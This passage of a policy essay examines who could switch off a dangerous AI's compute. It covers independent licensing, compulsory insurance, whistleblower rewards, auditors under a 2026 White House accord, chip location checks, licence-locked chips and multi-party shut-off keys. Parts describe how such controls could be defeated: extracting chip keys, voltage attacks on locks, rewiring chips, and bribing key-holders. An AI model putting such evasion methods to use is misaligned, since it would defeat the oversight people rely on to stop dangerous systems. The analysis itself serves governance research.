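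A company that stops developing its best AI has nothing to replace it that earns as much. It could more easily accept a delay of a few months, and evaluators could check each rival before the next training run. A permanent limit would need a penalty that outweighs years of profit, and only the United States and China seem able to impose one on each other's companies.

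## Can the decision be given to someone who does not profit?

Even if rivals agree to withhold compute, the decision stays with people who lose money by withholding it. A government could instead give the decision to someone who earns nothing from the AI, or change what the current controllers stand to lose. In the worked case, society gains from cutting off the AI when the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.4%, but the cloud provider gains only when it is above 8%. A good remedy would bring the provider's threshold down towards society's.

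### Licensing by an independent authority

Under a licensing system, a company needs an authority's permission before it trains or runs a powerful model. The authority's g and s then replace the company's. If the authority earns nothing from the AI and counts everyone's losses, its g is zero and its s is one. If those values are taken literally, the authority would refuse at any risk above zero, because it would be blamed for a disaster and get little credit for the AI's benefits. The law would have to make the authority consider what users and suppliers lose when it refuses, without giving it any of their money.

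Fees can bring the conflict of interest back. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power reactors, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. If an AI authority raised an annual budget of $500 million equally from ten licensed companies, refusing one of them a license would cost it $50 million a year. The US Food and Drug Administration avoids part of this problem by charging drug companies for an application whether or not it approves the drug, but it also collects yearly fees for drugs on the market.

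The authority also depends on the government that appoints it. Nuclear commissioners serve fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, years before his term ended. And a government may want the AI for itself. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. A government that wants fewer limits on a model is unlikely to let its own licensing authority switch the model off.

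Congress may soon take over part of the decision on chip exports. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Members of Congress have less reason than the president to protect the revenue share, but Nvidia lobbies them too. Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's Jensen Huang in December that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill by Banks.

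### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability raises s, the controller's share of the harm, but only up to what the controller can pay. A law could overcome that limit by requiring anyone who supplies a powerful AI to carry insurance. An insurer would charge at least the expected loss, which is p times the amount of cover, so the supplier would pay for the risk every year rather than only after a disaster. At a yearly risk of 1%, the provider in the worked case would need $175 billion of cover before the premium reached the $1.75 billion that changes its decision.

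Existing schemes are much smaller. US reactor operators must hold about $500 million of insurance for each site, and they share the cost of a worse accident among themselves, bringing total cover to around $16 billion. At a 1% risk, the premium for that much cover would be $160 million a year, or 8% of what the provider gives up by refusing. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2024, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes.

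Insurers earn premiums only while the AI runs, so they have a conflict of interest too. A small insurer could collect premiums for years and go bankrupt when the disaster came, so a regulator would have to check its reserves. Larger insurers may not want to sell the cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. If cover were compulsory and nobody sold it, the law would in effect ban running the AI.

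### Paying people to report violations

Rewards for whistleblowers raise q, the chance that an authority catches an unlawful supplier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, the reward for reporting Applied Materials' export violations, for which it paid $252 million, would be $25 million to $76 million, more than most engineers earn in a lifetime. If rewards raised q from 25% to 50% in the worked case, the fine needed would fall from $7 billion to $3.5 billion.

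Two bills in Congress deal with whistleblowers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report chip smuggling. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a month later, would protect AI workers from retaliation but offer them no reward for reporting. Neither is among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, and neither appears to have become law by early December 2026.

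A reward that depends on the fine is worthless when the offender is a front company with no assets, so the government would need a separate fund for such cases. Such a reward also gives an employee a reason to wait while the violation, and the eventual fine, grows. And there is no fine to share if the law allows a company to run a dangerous model.

### Auditors and the White House Accord

An outside auditor can improve the estimate of p and can raise q by finding violations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX promised to hire one when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The commitments are voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead,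 project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports, however, that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

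Each company hires its own auditor and will presumably pay it too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how much this matters. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

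The White House could copy this arrangement by collecting a fee from all six companies and assigning the auditors itself. But auditing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, because experts disagree about what a safe result looks like, and a second audit would not always show who was right. The administration might also choose lenient auditors if it wanted the models.

Even an honest auditor can't cut off anyone's compute. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign the accord, and nothing in the published deadlines requires a cloud provider to act on an unfavorable report.

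### Technical means

Hardware could enforce a refusal after the chips have left the seller. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for controlling compute and rates how close each is to use. The table gives the ratings for the mechanisms that matter most here and the term of the denial condition that each would change.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Term it changes |
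|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection | Deployable now | Raises q |
| Suspending a cloud account | Deployable now | None, because the provider still decides |
| Location checks by software, registries of chips | Near-term | Raises q |
| Chips that count their own operations | Needs research and development | Raises q |
| Chips that stop without a renewed licence | Needs research and development | Lowers r |
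| Training runs that several parties must approve | Speculative | Replaces the controller's g and s with those of other parties |

Most of the tools that work today help detect violations. No device that physically stops a chip from running can yet withstand an owner determined to bypass it.

### Chips that report their location

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can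 delay an answer but can't speed it up. A slow answer proves little by itself, since ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could answer the check from a computer in the permitted country. The check also can't reveal who is using a chip remotely, so it doesn't prevent remote access.

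Nvidia already has a tool for this, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's interview with Congress, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS can use the tool's records in its audits. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved more than four times that many to China by the end of 2025.

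Nvidia's change of position suggests that a seller's view of what is technically possible can depend on what it wants. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory chip tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Resellers also respond to incentives. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), one reseller says his company would adopt the Fleet Intelligence tool if it helped customers get approval for chips.

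The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks, so they would no longer depend on Nvidia's goodwill. It is one of three bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he had not signalled support before. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of passing, but it was not yet law in early December.

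The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Commerce could choose location signals, but it could also settle for "periodic" audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes the sensible point that an owner who knows when inspectors will come can hide the evidence first. Commerce, which would choose the mechanism, also approved the H200 sales.

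### Chips that need permission to keep working

A location check reveals a violation but leaves the chip running, whereas a licence lock would stop the chip. In one design that Ansari describes, the maker scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks with use and is topped up by a new licence signed with a secret key. When the allowance runs out, the block disables the circuits it controls. The blocks need about 40,000 transistors each, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In a milder design, an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal speed.

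Such a lock would stop a chip unless someone acted to keep it running, whereas someone has to act to stop an AI on ordinary chips. The lock would also lower r, because a barred developer could not use smuggled or second-hand chips without a licence for them. It would still work if the developer spread its training over many sites, as start-ups have done for models of up to 10 billion parameters.

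The main practical difficulty is time. Ansari cites an estimate that the lock would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough locked chips were in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer will by then need less than a four-hundredth of today's amount, and old chips without a lock might be enough. Ansari also warns that the lock depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last that long.

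Owners would try to break the locks. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look for software flaws, which good design can mostly prevent. Well-funded criminals could disturb a chip's voltage as it checks a licence. A state could cut open a chip and rewire it in a laboratory, but it could not do this to thousands of chips, so it would do better to tamper with the chip's design or manufacture. Ansari therefore argues that locks should aim to make cheating expensive and leave traces that inspectors can find. That standard seems reasonable for restraining a company that wants to save money, but a government that expects a decisive advantage from AI might not care about leaving traces.

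### Objections from Nvidia and China

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, and a single flaw could put all of them at risk. The company compares the switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake, kept by the dealer. It also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and customers did not trust it.

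Hacking is a real danger, since anyone who stole the signing key could threaten to stop every locked chip. But the design of a licence lock could be published for outside experts to examine. A law could confine the locks to data centre chips, which would spare scanners and game consoles, and could require several keys so that stealing one would not be enough. A lock designed in a hurry might also fail to restrain anyone. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed the Clipper Chip's best-known flaw, which was that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access.

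Nvidia prefers optional software that customers control. Chip smugglers would not choose to install it, and Nvidia has partly conceded this by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose off switches, because foreign customers may not buy chips that Washington can disable.

China's government has raised that concern. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American experts had revealed that remote shut-off technology was mature, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. The regulator does not appear to have published evidence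 of a backdoor, and Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it another reason to discourage purchases of the H20.

But Chinese buyers may worry about a future lock even without proof, because Congress is openly discussing chip controls. If China responded by buying only domestic chips, the lock would restrain nobody there. That would suit an American government that wants China to have fewer Nvidia chips, but it would fail anyone hoping to stop a dangerous AI wherever it runs.

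### Shut-off by several parties

Several parties could share the keys, so that a chip or a training run needs signatures from more than one of them. If ten key-holders must all sign, any one of them can stop the AI by refusing, whereas without shared keys a single willing supplier could keep it running. The decision then falls to whichever key-holder has the least to gain from the AI or the most to fear from it.

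The number of signatures required matters a lot. Suppose five parties hold keys. If an AI is dangerous, each has only a 60% chance of voting to stop it, because some of them profit from it. If it is safe, each still has a 5% chance of voting to stop it for selfish reasons.

| Votes needed to stop the AI | Chance of stopping a dangerous AI | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 23% |
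| Two | 91% | 2% |
| Three | 68% | 0.1% |
| Five | 8% | Almost zero |

Ansari describes proposals that would require approval from all or a majority of a chosen set of governments. With five governments, a unanimity rule lets any one of them stop the AI, while under a majority rule three must object to stop it. In this example, requiring four approvals works better than either rule because it stops most dangerous AI and seldom lets a selfish government block safe AI.

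These figures assume that the parties decide independently. If all five earn money from the same AI company, they may all vote to keep its model running, and the company could also pay them for their signatures. The company would have to win over all five parties if any one of them could stop the AI, but only three if stopping it took three votes.

Nobody has built a prototype. Ansari lists open questions about who would choose the key-holders, how they would store the keys, and what should happen when one of them doesn't answer. If silence counts as refusal, a broken connection could stop a data centre. If it counts as consent, a party could keep a dangerous AI running by doing nothing.

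### Who controls the off switch?

An off switch also gives its holder power over everyone who depends on the chips. Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year from AI that runs on locked chips. If it has no other supply, the holder could demand almost that much to leave the chips on. If it could replace half of its compute, the holder could demand at most about $50 billion. The share of compute that can't be replaced, 1 − r, determines both how well the switch restrains a dangerous AI and how much its holder can extort, so improving the switch for one purpose also improves it for the other.

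Ansari considers this objection to remote shut-off more political than technical. The United States dominates chip design, and countries that import chips would resist giving it the power to turn those chips off. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent but can't disable the plants remotely. Within a country, established AI companies might capture the licensing body and use it against academics and small competitors, and an authoritarian government might use it against its critics.

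Defenders can reply that this power is already concentrated, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute and the US government decides who may import the best chips. But a lock would add to the power of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, neither of which can at present stop a chip in someone else's data centre. Legislators could limit the danger by applying locks only to very large clusters and requiring the holder to publish every use. They could also require the holder to slow chips in steps before stopping them, much as Wiles proposes.

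Public or shared ownership is a more ambitious answer. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* builds on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for centuries without private owners or state control. The communities that lasted tended to let users help write the rules, to choose monitors who answered to the users, and to punish first violations mildly and repeated ones more severely. The paper treats pools of publicly funded compute, such as the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, as possible beginnings of a similar system for AI.

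A public pool that gives researchers free computing time loses no rent when it refuses one of them, so its g is close to zero. But it can refuse only its own users, and even JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, less than 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An AI collective would also have a weaker motive for restraint than Ostrom's communities had. Villagers who overfished ruined their own catch, but most of the harm from a dangerous AI would fall on people outside the collective. To give those people a say, the collective would have to include representatives of the wider public.

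If public bodies owned most of the world's compute, they could refuse it to almost anyone. But selling it would make them as dependent on AI income as the rentier states in Kulveit and colleagues' comparison are on resource income. They could avoid this by giving the computing time away, but they would then have to pay for the chips out of taxes.
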